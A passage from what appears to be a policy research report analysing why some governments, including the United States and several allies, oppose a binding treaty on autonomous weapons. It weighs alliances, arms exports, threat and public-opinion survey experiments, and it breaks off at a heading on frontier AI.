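Twelve governments opposed a binding instrument in the April 2025 tally, including the United States and six of its treaty allies: Australia, Estonia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States has 35 main allies, counting the other 31 members of NATO plus Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. A 1947 treaty also links it to much of Latin America, but those countries are not counted here because few governments there plan their defence around the treaty. Of the 35 allies, 17% opposed a binding instrument, compared with 3% of the 159 countries in the tally other than the United States and these allies.

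That gap is large, but 29 allies were not opponents, and most of the six allied opponents have a dangerous neighbour, a big arms industry or both. How allies respond when Washington takes a position, and especially when it drops one, is better evidence of whether the alliance itself matters.

### Why allies might take the same position

NATO forces would fight under joint commands, sharing radar pictures and targeting data. If Norway joined a treaty against some class of autonomous drone and the United States stayed out, a Norwegian officer in a joint headquarters might break the law by helping to plan an American strike with those drones. Governments negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 dealt with this problem by including an article that lets members take part in operations with states outside the treaty. Campaigners regard the article as a loophole, but a protocol on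 autonomous weapons could contain something similar. Shared purchases are a harder problem, because a government that has ordered the same drones as its ally also has money and training at stake.

Dependence on a stronger ally may also shape a state's position. A government that expects another country to defend it has little to gain from annoying that country over a non-binding text. If dependence drives allies' positions, the most exposed allies should stay closest to Washington and follow when US policy changes.

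But an alliance can make limits easier to accept, since a security guarantee lowers L in the earlier calculation. This works only while the protected government trusts the guarantee. The eastern-flank states left the mine ban treaty just as American help began to look less certain.

Older treaties suggest when each of these effects is stronger. By 2012 every NATO member except the United States had joined the mine ban. No NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which had 74 parties by October 2025. NATO's security guarantee depends on nuclear weapons but never depended on mines, so allies seem free to give up weapons that the guarantee does not need. It isn't yet clear whether the guarantee will come to depend on autonomous weapons. Creutz reports that the American government adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force in January 2026. The more NATO's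 plans depend on such a force, the harder it will probably be for allies to give up autonomous weapons.

### Who signed the texts on military AI

Since 2023 governments have been able to endorse four non-binding texts on the military use of AI. The United States led one, the Political Declaration. The other three came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

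| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 46 at launch, 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The figure for The Hague comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, which adds that Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council to stay out. The South Korean foreign ministry's count for the Blueprint comes from *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), and the count of 54 comes from Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

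None of these texts limits weapons as a treaty would. The Declaration's ten measures include keeping military AI within a responsible human chain of command and reducing unintended bias and accidents, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Creutz takes the Declaration as a sign that Washington did not want a binding instrument. But Austria, which leads the campaign for one, endorsed the Declaration and agreed to chair one of its working groups. An endorsement is therefore better evidence of a government's willingness to join an American project than of its views on a treaty.

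The A Coruña declaration is a more useful test of whether allies follow the United States, because the United States declined to sign it. According to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 85 countries attended the summit and 35 signed on the day. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including 24 of the 31 other NATO members and all four Asian and Pacific allies, so 28 of the 35 allies (80%) have endorsed it.

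The seven missing NATO members are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. Five of them are among the nine members that border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, and the other two are among the remaining 22 allies in NATO. If the absences were random, the chance that five or more of the seven would be border states would be about 1 in 85. As with the 2024 vote, this figure overstates the evidence, because the Baltic states and Poland often decide together.

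Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia did not sign the Spanish text, although all three were among the 45 states that joined the United States when the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) went into operation. The principles in the two documents were similar in kind, and Russia was already at war with Ukraine in 2023. The American position had changed by the time of the Spanish text, so the three states' absence fits the idea that exposed states avoid offending their protector. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, mentions the fear in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland.

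Other signatures don't fit this explanation well. Denmark, which Greenland belongs to, endorsed the text. So did Finland, Norway, Romania and Hungary, which are all on the same border. Ukraine also endorsed it, though it needs American intelligence and weapons more than any NATO member does.

Another explanation for the absences does not involve Washington. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and the sharing of information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". It is more concrete than the texts of the earlier summits, but still not very concrete. RSIS notes that the drafters left out three of the five main recommendations of an expert commission, including a binding agreement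 on human control over nuclear launch decisions. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", since they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with adversaries. That worry would be strongest near Russia whatever Washington did, so the five absences at the Russian border support the threat explanation about as well as the alliance explanation.

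### When Washington changed its vote

General Assembly votes are a better test because the United States switched from yes to no on two subjects within a year, while its allies' neighbours and enemies stayed the same.

The Assembly voted on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it also voted on a new text about AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, which asked for a three-day exchange of views among governments. The American delegation objected that it might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The results below are those the UN reported from the plenary of 1 December 2025.

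| Subject | US vote in 2024 | US vote in 2025 | 2025 result | Allies voting no in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Yes | No | 167–5–5 | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No | 164–6–7 | None |
| AI in nuclear command | No such text | No | 118–9–44 | France, United Kingdom |

None of the 35 allies voted with the United States on the military AI resolution, and none abstained. Two allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored it, even though South Korea relies on American troops stationed on its soil. On autonomous weapons, the United States voted yes one year and no the next. Poland and Türkiye abstained both times, while the Baltic states and Romania apparently moved to yes in the second vote.

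Sixteen UN members missed each of the first two votes, and some allies may have stayed away to avoid a choice. Allies may also need more than a few weeks to adjust. But when the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again in October 2026, the United States still had no ally among the five states that voted no, according to Løvold. Nine states abstained, possibly including a few allies.

France and the United Kingdom voted with the United States on the nuclear command resolution, but they also have nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that all nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, with Russia and North Korea among those opposed. France and the United Kingdom therefore had the same reason to object as the United States, and may not have been following its lead.

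The governments that moved with Washington on autonomous weapons were outside the group of 35. Israel went from abstaining to voting no. Argentina went from voting yes to abstaining, and it also abstained on military AI and voted no on nuclear command. Argentina faces no serious threat and does not depend on American protection, but its president, Javier Milei, admires Donald Trump. Leaders' shared outlook seems to have influenced votes that year more than defence treaties did.

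This is good evidence against the simple claim that allies copy American votes, but weaker evidence about whether they would follow the United States on a treaty. The United States opposed a binding instrument under both Joe Biden and Trump, so its switch concerned the UN's role more than the weapons. An ally could ignore Washington's position on a three-day meeting but still follow it on a protocol. In November 2026, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement, as the United States did, though Japan had already argued for one in 2024 for reasons of its own.

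### Allies that want a treaty

Belgium has departed further from the American position than any other ally. It was the only NATO member to co-sponsor the 2025 resolution, according to a list published by Stop Killer Robots, and one of the seven states that proposed the one-year timetable for a protocol in October 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the seven as the leaders of the majority at the Review Conference. Belgium also warned the First Committee that failure to agree a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Norway did not join the seven, but it asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", according to Løvold.

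Belgium hosts NATO's headquarters and depends on the alliance for its defence, yet it has often acted early to restrict weapons. It outlawed landmines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, before the treaties on either. It is therefore hard to argue that dependence on an alliance is enough to keep a government from speaking out. Belgium's example fits the idea that a security guarantee makes it easier for a state to accept limits on weapons. It would fit equally well if Belgium simply felt safe because it is far from Russia, or if Belgian voters and parliamentarians cared about the subject.

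Only two of the 35 allies, Belgium and the Philippines, were among the 31 sponsors of the 2025 resolution. That is 6% of allies, compared with about 18% of other states. Perhaps allies are willing to vote for a text that Washington dislikes but less willing to sponsor it.

Russia's allies have not all voted with it. Belarus has done so every time, but Kazakhstan and Armenia co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. Kazakhstan belongs to Russia's main military alliance and shares a very long border with Russia, and Armenia has frozen its membership of the alliance but not left. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have never voted no or abstained in the plenary. North Korea abstained in 2023, signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in June 2024, and has voted no since. This is the only case in which a state's vote changed soon after it formed a new alliance, and the change may also be due to the 2024 text,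 which was stronger than the previous one. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, between the first and second votes, and voted yes both times.

### How arms makers could shape a position

Defence companies can influence a government in several ways, which leave different kinds of evidence. They lobby, and they often know more about the weapons than the diplomats do. They also provide jobs, so a member of parliament with a drone factory in the constituency has reason to support the industry without being lobbied. A government that plans to export may fear that buyers will avoid a weapon whose legality is in doubt. The state is usually the industry's main customer and sometimes its owner, so the ministry that chooses which weapons to buy also advises on which to restrict.

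A treaty's effect on arms exporters depends partly on its wording. Rules on use would have little effect on an exporter whose customers stayed outside the treaty. A ban on developing, producing or transferring a weapon would restrict the exporter directly. The decision to drop design and development from the expert group's final report therefore suited manufacturers as well as armies.

Direct evidence of lobbying on the Geneva talks is thin. Few countries make lobbyists register, and American filings list the client, fee and subject but not what a company wanted a delegation to say. The remaining evidence is mostly similarity between government and industry positions. Klare observes that the American objection to the military AI resolution reflects claims by technology executives that even mild international controls threaten their work. Their agreement does not show that the executives persuaded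 the government, which had its own stated aim of dominating AI. Türkiye's delegate made the demand in the talks that most openly favoured industry, which was that no one should have to share source code or training data.

Industry does not always resist limits, and in one documented dispute a company wanted stricter limits than its customer did. Creutz describes how the Pentagon ended its cooperation with Anthropic, an American AI company, in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company was labelled a supply chain risk. Firms whose main business is weapons may behave differently.

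Companies also affect the talks through the weapons they sell, even without contacting diplomats. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* that states change their idea of acceptable human control by designing and using weapons, often without public debate. Armies have used air-defence systems with automated targeting for decades. Operators may have little time to veto a target and little understanding of how the system chose it, and this reduced role has come to seem normal. On this argument, selling such systems can weaken a future rule on human control.

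Arms makers also have reason to describe their products as human-controlled. The head of STM, which builds the Kargu-2, has said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. If so, a ban on weapons that work without human control would have little effect on STM, and something else, such as plans for later models, would have to explain Türkiye's resistance to a binding instrument.

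How often a delegation speaks is a rough sign of how much it has at stake. Automated Decision Research recorded 49 countries speaking at the expert group's March 2026 session. Of the 26 most active, eight (31%) did not support a binding instrument, while opponents make up about 6% of all countries. By the last morning of the final session in September, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more, and all three are large arms exporters. But Austria and Pakistan were the second and third most active in March, and neither exports many weapons, so conviction or fear can also lead a delegation to speak often.

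### Arms exports compared with positions

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates each country's share of world exports of major weapons over five-year periods. The table shows SIPRI's estimates for 2020–24 alongside countries' positions on a binding instrument.

| State | Share of world arms exports, 2020–24 | Position on a binding instrument |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | Opposes |
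| Russia | 7.8% | Opposes |
| China | 5.9% | Reportedly open to a protocol, with a narrow definition of the weapons |
| Israel | 3.1% | Opposes |
| South Korea | 2.2% | Opposes |
| Türkiye | 1.7% | Opposes, though not in the April 2025 tally |
| Brazil | Under 1% | Wants a protocol |
| Austria | Under 1% | Wants a protocol |
| Estonia | Under 1% | Opposes |

SIPRI's list of the hundred largest arms companies in 2024 shows a similar pattern, with 39 American companies, eight Chinese, five Turkish, four South Korean and three Israeli. Russia had two, both large groups that combine many manufacturers.

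Five of the world's ten largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel and South Korea) were among the twelve opponents, compared with seven of the other 185 countries in the tally (4%). This association is considerably stronger than the one with American alliances. It also conflicts with Risse's null result for arms producers, though Risse used a cruder measure.

Large arms exports alone do not produce opposition. France is the world's second-largest arms exporter, and Germany, Italy and Spain are also in the top ten, yet none of them was on the list of opponents. Creutz names France, Germany and Italy among the leading supporters of the two-tier approach, though these governments could accept it either as a treaty or in a softer form.

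Estonia is the opposite case, since it exports very few arms but still opposes a binding instrument. Its best-known arms company, Milrem Robotics, which is controlled by an Emirati state group, makes tracked robot vehicles that armies can fit with guns. Estonia's arms industry is therefore tiny by SIPRI's measure but relevant to autonomous weapons. Its opposition could come from the company's interests, the threat from Russia or its alliance with the United States, and the export figures don't show which.

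The kind of weapons a country makes probably matters more than the quantity. Embraer, Brazil's main arms exporter, sells piloted transport and light attack aircraft, and Austria is best known for pistols. Neither country would lose its main arms business under a protocol on autonomous weapons, so supporting one would do little harm to their arms industries. SIPRI counts ships, aircraft, armoured vehicles and missiles much better than cheap drones, so Türkiye's 1.7% share of global arms exports likely understates its stake in the talks. Published figures on sales of weapons with autonomous functions would be a better measure, but governments do not agree on which weapons those are.

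### Why threat and industry go together

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic data set on which countries acquired drones. Countries with security threats, including territorial disputes and terrorism, were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were also more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted whether a country would obtain the most sophisticated ones.

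The result on regimes is nearly the reverse of Rosendorf's finding that democracies and autocracies were less likely than regimes in between to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The governments that built armed drones seem mostly to have been those that did not want such a ban. Neither study shows this directly, since one covers acquisition and the other stated positions, and most of the drones in the 2017 data are piloted from the ground. Still, the match makes it more likely that capacity links drone acquisition to positions on a ban.

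If threat leads a government to want drones, and it has the wealth and engineers to build them, its new industry gives it a reason to resist limits. A regression that holds industry constant would then miss part of the effect of threat, just as controlling for NATO membership can. Leaving industry out would instead overstate the effect of threat, because the estimate would include the effects of industries that arose for other reasons, such as France's wish to be independent of American suppliers.

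Israel, South Korea and Türkiye all expanded their arms industries after a foreign supplier or protector reduced its support. France, then Israel's main source of aircraft, imposed an embargo in 1967. The United States withdrew a division from South Korea in 1971 and cut off arms to Türkiye in 1975 after its invasion of Cyprus. All three governments saw themselves as under threat and decided to rely less on foreign support. Today they are among the eleven largest arms exporters and resist a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. It is somewhat artificial to separate threat, alliance and industry as explanations for their position, because each helped produce the others. But their companies now sell worldwide, and that commercial interest would remain even if their neighbours became friendly.

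### Where the three predictors can be separated

The table sorts selected states by whether they face a serious threat of attack, whether they are among the 35 American allies, and whether they were among the ten largest arms exporters in 2020–24. Some countries have only one of these three features.

| Exposed | US ally | Large exporter | Opposed in April 2025 | Not opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
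| Yes | Yes | Yes | South Korea | – |
| Yes | Yes | No | Estonia, Japan, Poland | Philippines, Finland, Lithuania |
| Yes | No | Yes | Israel, Russia | China |
| Yes | No | No | Belarus, India, North Korea | Armenia, Moldova, Pakistan |
| No | Yes | Yes | United Kingdom | France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
| No | Yes | No | Australia | Belgium, Canada, Portugal |
| No | No | Yes | United States | – |
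| No | No | No | – | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand |

All twelve opponents have at least one of the features, and the countries with none include several of the treaty's leading advocates. This is consistent with each feature adding to opposition. Sorting the countries is a matter of judgement, though, and the United States could count as exposed because of its rivalries with China and Russia. Apart from the United States, no safe country outside the American alliances is a large arms exporter, so one can't observe the effect of a big arms industry on its own.

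Comparing NATO members with one another holds alliance membership constant. Two of the nine border members (Estonia and Poland) were opponents, as was one of the five large exporters other than the United States (the United Kingdom). None of the remaining 17 members was. The rate of opposition was therefore about 20% among both border members and large exporters, but the comparison rests on three governments. Counting Türkiye as an opponent, as its statements would justify, would raise the rate among the remaining members from zero to one in 17.

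Australia is the best single case for the US alliance affecting a state's position. It has no hostile state nearby and exports few weapons, but it has tied its defence plans closely to the United States through AUKUS, a 2021 pact that also includes the United Kingdom and covers joint work on AI and autonomous systems. All three AUKUS members were among the twelve opponents. Australia also voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2024, did not join the United States in voting no in 2025, and endorsed the A Coruña text. It seems more likely to be protecting weapons it plans to build and use with the United States than following American instructions, though concern about China could also explain its positions.

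Three of the four Asian and Pacific allies were opponents, compared with three of the 31 in NATO. Governments may find it easier to differ from Washington in a group of thirty than alone. But Japan and South Korea also have more dangerous neighbours than most of NATO, and the Philippines, which has the same kind of alliance treaty, wants a protocol.

If the United States accepted a binding instrument during the talks of 2027 and 2028, the responses of Australia, Japan and Estonia would show whether they had objected independently or followed the American position. More votes like those held so far would provide much less evidence.

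## Survey experiments on threat and support for autonomous weapons

Researchers cannot change Estonia's distance from Russia to see whether its government would vote differently, but they can change what survey respondents read about threats. They can tell some respondents that a hostile country is building autonomous weapons and leave this out for others. If respondents are assigned at random, the two groups will on average be equally rich, hawkish and well informed, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the text. This separates the effect of threat from the effects of alliances, arms industries and diplomatic habit, which a comparison of only twelve opposing governments cannot do.

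These survey experiments question citizens, who don't write a delegation's instructions. Reading about a threat is also a weak substitute for having an army across the border, and it may have little effect in a country where everyone has known about that army for years.

### What moved American opinion

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans about autonomous weapons without giving them any context and found that a majority opposed them. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then tested how firm that opposition was. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was 61% among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives. It was 41% when the weapons were described as being for offensive use and no more effective than others, according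 to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys on AI.

That 20-point gap comes from changing two things at once, and neither is a threat to the country. Horowitz tested something closer to a threat by telling respondents that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, and support rose then too.

In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the academic international politics blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had used leading questions. She also thought he had given people only reasons to like the weapons, never a scenario in which they malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She pointed out that half of his respondents stayed opposed after hearing that the weapons were necessary and effective. That figure is incompatible with 61% in favour, so she was presumably describing another version of the question.

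The dispute mattered because campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had measured how context shapes opinion and had not tried to measure the public conscience. He expected that a scenario in which the weapons performed worse would simply deepen the opposition Carpenter had already found, so he left it out.

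Carpenter is more convincing about what Americans think when nobody is trying to persuade them. But Horowitz's method is the right one for studying threat, because governments do justify weapons by pointing to what their rivals are building.

Later American surveys also suggest that threat raises support for autonomous weapons, though the effect is modest where its size is known. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports that in samples from 2018 and 2020, average support was 2.03 in general and 2.31 for situations of high importance to national security. This compares answers to different questions, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised test. In a Gallup poll of September 2025, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons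 — until China builds them* (2025).

None of these surveys asked about limits on autonomous weapons. A person can want the weapons because a rival is building them and still prefer that neither side have them. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked 2,500 Americans about both the weapons and limits. Information that rivals were already developing autonomous weapons increased support for the weapons, but competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

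This is the most relevant experimental result on whether threat pushes governments away from limits. It fits the earlier calculation if danger raises the gains and losses from a limit in the same proportion. We would also expect it if people think a country can arm and negotiate at the same time, as South Korea's government has long thought about North Korea.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a sample of 2,500 can miss small effects. If the researchers split it into three equal groups, a difference between two of them would have to be about five percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Second, information that allies were developing the weapons also increased support. An ally's weapons don't threaten Americans, so at least part of the effect must come from something other than fear, perhaps a wish to keep up or a sense that the weapons have become normal.

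### Accuracy matters more than the enemy's identity

Most experiments on this subject vary the weapon but not the level of threat. For example, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied how autonomous a system was and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for the operator when civilians die.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. A commander could send a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone, and respondents said which they preferred. The story's five versions varied the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target and whether military leaders were named as responsible for civilian deaths.

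Respondents mostly disliked the autonomous drone, but their preferences shifted quickly towards it when its risk of error was even slightly lower. This change was not trivial, because with about 200 people per version, a shift has to be roughly ten points to stand out clearly from chance (somewhat less if nearly everyone prefers the same drone). Naming a responsible officer made no detectable difference. Concern for human dignity was only weakly associated with opposition, although it is one of the campaigners' main arguments.

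American experiments typically use insurgents as the enemy, which may make approval of autonomous weapons look higher than it is, because few people mind what happens to terrorists. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of misidentified targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they could not choose their tests after seeing the results.

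Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that information about targeting risk had a significant effect on support for autonomous weapons, while the enemy's identity did not. Respondents in all four countries reacted to the risk information in much the same way, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others.

The null result supports only limited conclusions. Every respondent read about some enemy, so the experiment compares two kinds of danger, not danger with safety. It also provides little information about the enemy's strength. The result does suggest that the earlier American findings were not just an effect of choosing terrorists as targets. It also gives campaigners a reason to worry, because engineers can improve accuracy. If autonomous weapons come to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, opposition that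 depends on mistakes should shrink in both safe and threatened countries.

### Nine publics, two of them next to a feared neighbour

The experiments above varied what people read, but none included a public that lives beside a likely attacker. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including Finland and Taiwan, in early 2026. Because it was an ordinary survey, it shows which attitudes go together but not which causes which.

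Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate):

- finding enemy supply routes in satellite images
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying targets for future air strikes
- suggesting attack options during combat
- a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention

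The autonomous defence system was the least popular option in every country. In Finland, average ratings ranged from 5.04 for the satellite images to 4.22 for the autonomous defence system. In Taiwan they ranged only from 5.40 to 5.06, so respondents there barely distinguished between image analysis and a system that can kill.

The table ranks the nine publics by their rating of that autonomous system. The next two columns, also on scales from 1 to 7, show how beneficial people think AI is for society and how willing they are to accept military force. The last column refers to the April 2025 tally of governments.

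| Public | Autonomous system | AI is beneficial | Hawkish views | Government opposed a binding instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.00 | 4.30 | Not a UN member |
| China | 4.98 | 5.24 | 5.27 | No |
| Spain | 4.87 | 4.69 | 4.27 | No |
| Italy | 4.65 | 4.45 | 3.72 | No |
| France | 4.42 | 4.25 | 4.80 | No |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.55 | 4.89 | Yes |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.11 | 4.81 | No |
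| Germany | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.02 | No |
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.37 | 4.94 | Yes |

The two exposed publics differ widely in their support. Taiwan, which is next to the country it fears, ranks at the top, while Finland ranks near the bottom, well below Spain, which has no hostile army nearby. People in different countries use such scales differently, so the averages are only roughly comparable, but a strong effect of exposure should still have put Finland above Spain.

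Attitudes to AI itself explain more. Across all six uses, each extra point on the benefits scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. Average support over the six uses was 0.51 points higher in Taiwan than in Finland, and Taiwan's more favourable view of AI accounts for about 0.40 points of that gap. Finns are more hawkish, which should have narrowed the gap by about 0.09 points.

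Hawkishness is still the second-strongest predictor, and one would expect it to be more common in countries exposed to threats. A person who scores 6 on that scale would rate military AI about 0.7 points higher than an otherwise similar person who scores 2. But only about 5% of the variation in support is between countries. The rest is among people in the same country, who face the same neighbours. National exposure can't directly explain more than that 5%, though some people may feel the same danger more than others do.

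Distrust of a particular power had small effects. In Finland, support for military AI was 0.05 points higher for each point lower a person's trust in Russia was. Someone who did not trust Russia at all would be only about 0.3 points more supportive than someone who trusted it completely. The figure was the same in Spain and Italy and nearly the same in Germany, so distrust of Russia did not matter more in Finland, which borders Russia, than in the other three countries. Jungherr and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, and the Finnish estimate only just differs from zero. In Taiwan, trust in China had no clear association with support.

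Other results don't fit a simple threat explanation. Each additional point of confidence in international rules was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Support rose by the same amount with each additional point of perceived AI risk. The researchers suggest that some respondents may fear AI and therefore not want their own army to be without it, which would be a small-scale security dilemma. Alternatively, people who follow AI closely may see more of both its benefits and its risks. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

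The high scores probably depend partly on wording. Taiwanese respondents gave the autonomous system 5.06, but they also agreed, with an average of 5.71, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The survey called the weapon a "defence system", which may make people in an exposed country think of interceptors shooting down an invader's drones. The Philippines wanted to exempt interceptors from a protocol.

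No survey described here covers Ukraine. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko 2025) describes one attempt to study a public at war. Lushenko and his co-authors fielded an experiment on drone strikes in the United States and designed a replication in Israel to see how the war in Gaza may affect opinion. They varied how the targets appear and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. Israel and the United States differ in much besides war, so a difference between the two samples would not by itself show how war affects opinion.

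### Officers and legislators

There is much less evidence about ministers, officials and officers, who matter most for a government's position. Soldiers, at least, don't seem to favor autonomous weapons more than civilians do. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. That survey is thirteen years old and came before any army had much experience with small drones.

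More recent studies of military samples mostly concern trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public to see who relies too readily on a machine's advice and who rejects it too readily. Other researchers have asked senior American officers which features of an AI system would make them trust it in strategic decisions. An experiment on British members of parliament did include a serious threat, a future Russian invasion of Estonia, but it tested whether automating nuclear weapons makes a leader's threats more credible.

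No experiment seems to have tested whether danger changes how legislators, officers or diplomats view a treaty on autonomous weapons. One obstacle is sample size. Even if all 101 members of Estonia's parliament took part, in two groups of about 50, the experiment would reliably detect only shifts of about 28 percentage points or more, which is larger than the gap Horowitz produced by changing two things at once. Detecting a five-point shift would take around 1,600 people in each group, far more than any foreign ministry could supply. Researchers could pool legislators from several countries, but differences between the countries would again complicate the results.

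### From public opinion to a delegation's instructions

A parliament, a defence ministry and a foreign ministry stand between voters and a delegate in Geneva, but public opinion still has some influence on officials. In experiments on other questions, British politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing poll results, and public resistance made American officers warier of recommending force. So a public that cared strongly about autonomous weapons could probably influence its government's position.

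Few people seem to feel strongly about autonomous weapons. In the nine-country survey, 28.5% of respondents in France chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Horowitz similarly argued that Americans know little about these weapons and may be giving answers they had not thought about before.

The American vote in the General Assembly also went from yes to no between 2024 and 2025 without any sign of a big change in public opinion. At baseline in the 2016 experiment, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% favoured them, and the Gallup poll nine years later found 48% and 39%. The questions and samples differed, so the close match is partly luck.

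Comparing countries shows a similar pattern. The British and American governments both opposed a binding instrument, yet their publics rated the autonomous system 4.10 on average, compared with 4.55 in the six other UN members surveyed. Of the nine publics, only the British rated it below the midpoint of the scale. If governments followed their voters, Britain should be among the treaty's supporters and Spain among the doubters. Public opinion and government policy also differ in South Korea and Türkiye, where large majorities opposed the weapons in 2018.

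Human Rights Watch (2019) used the 2018 poll to urge governments to work for a ban. The experiments weaken that argument because they show that opposition softens when people are given a military reason for the weapons. A government that dislikes limits can therefore tell voters what its rivals are building and expect some of them to drop their opposition. Governments may influence public opinion at least as much as it influences them. Delegations in the expert group almost never make this argument about rivals, but they are addressing other diplomats. A defence minister asking parliament for money has a strong reason to use it.

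### Agreement and conflict with the country data

The experiments agree best with Risse's finding that states with rivals support arms control about as much as states without them. Information about competitors did not change Americans' support for limits, and living near Russia did not make Finns unusually supportive of autonomous weapons. Finland's government also fits the finding well, since it backed negotiations in 2025 while preparing to buy landmines. This evidence is limited because the American study covers one powerful and fairly safe country, and the Finnish figures measure attitudes toward weapons rather than treaties.

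The survey experiments fit less well with the finding that states do worse on arms control when their rival is a major power. Nothing in the experiments suggests that people care who the enemy is. But the experiments compared a terrorist group with an aggressive state, not a weak state with a strong one, and foreign ministry officials have reason to consider a rival's bargaining power that survey respondents don't. If Risse is right about how treaties favour major powers, the effect would appear in ministries but not in polls.

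The experiments also leave out capacity, which predicted positions better than threat did in the comparisons of countries. Respondents in the American studies all live in a country that can build any autonomous weapon it wants. No researcher has yet told people in a threatened country that their army could not obtain the weapon, or that the enemy was already ahead, and then asked about a binding treaty. Glaser's argument implies that support for the treaty would rise in both cases. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run in Estonia, Finland, Poland and Japan. Researchers should also report the spread of answers, not only the average.

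## What the pattern suggests for coalitions to restrict frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are trained by a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China. In 2025 and 2026, scientists and governments proposed limits on these models that would need the same kind of agreement as limits on autonomous weapons. No international body has voted on such a limit, so applying lessons from the weapons talks is mostly inference. Two declarations on frontier AI from late 2026 have public lists of signatories, which allow a first check of that inference.

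### The proposals so far

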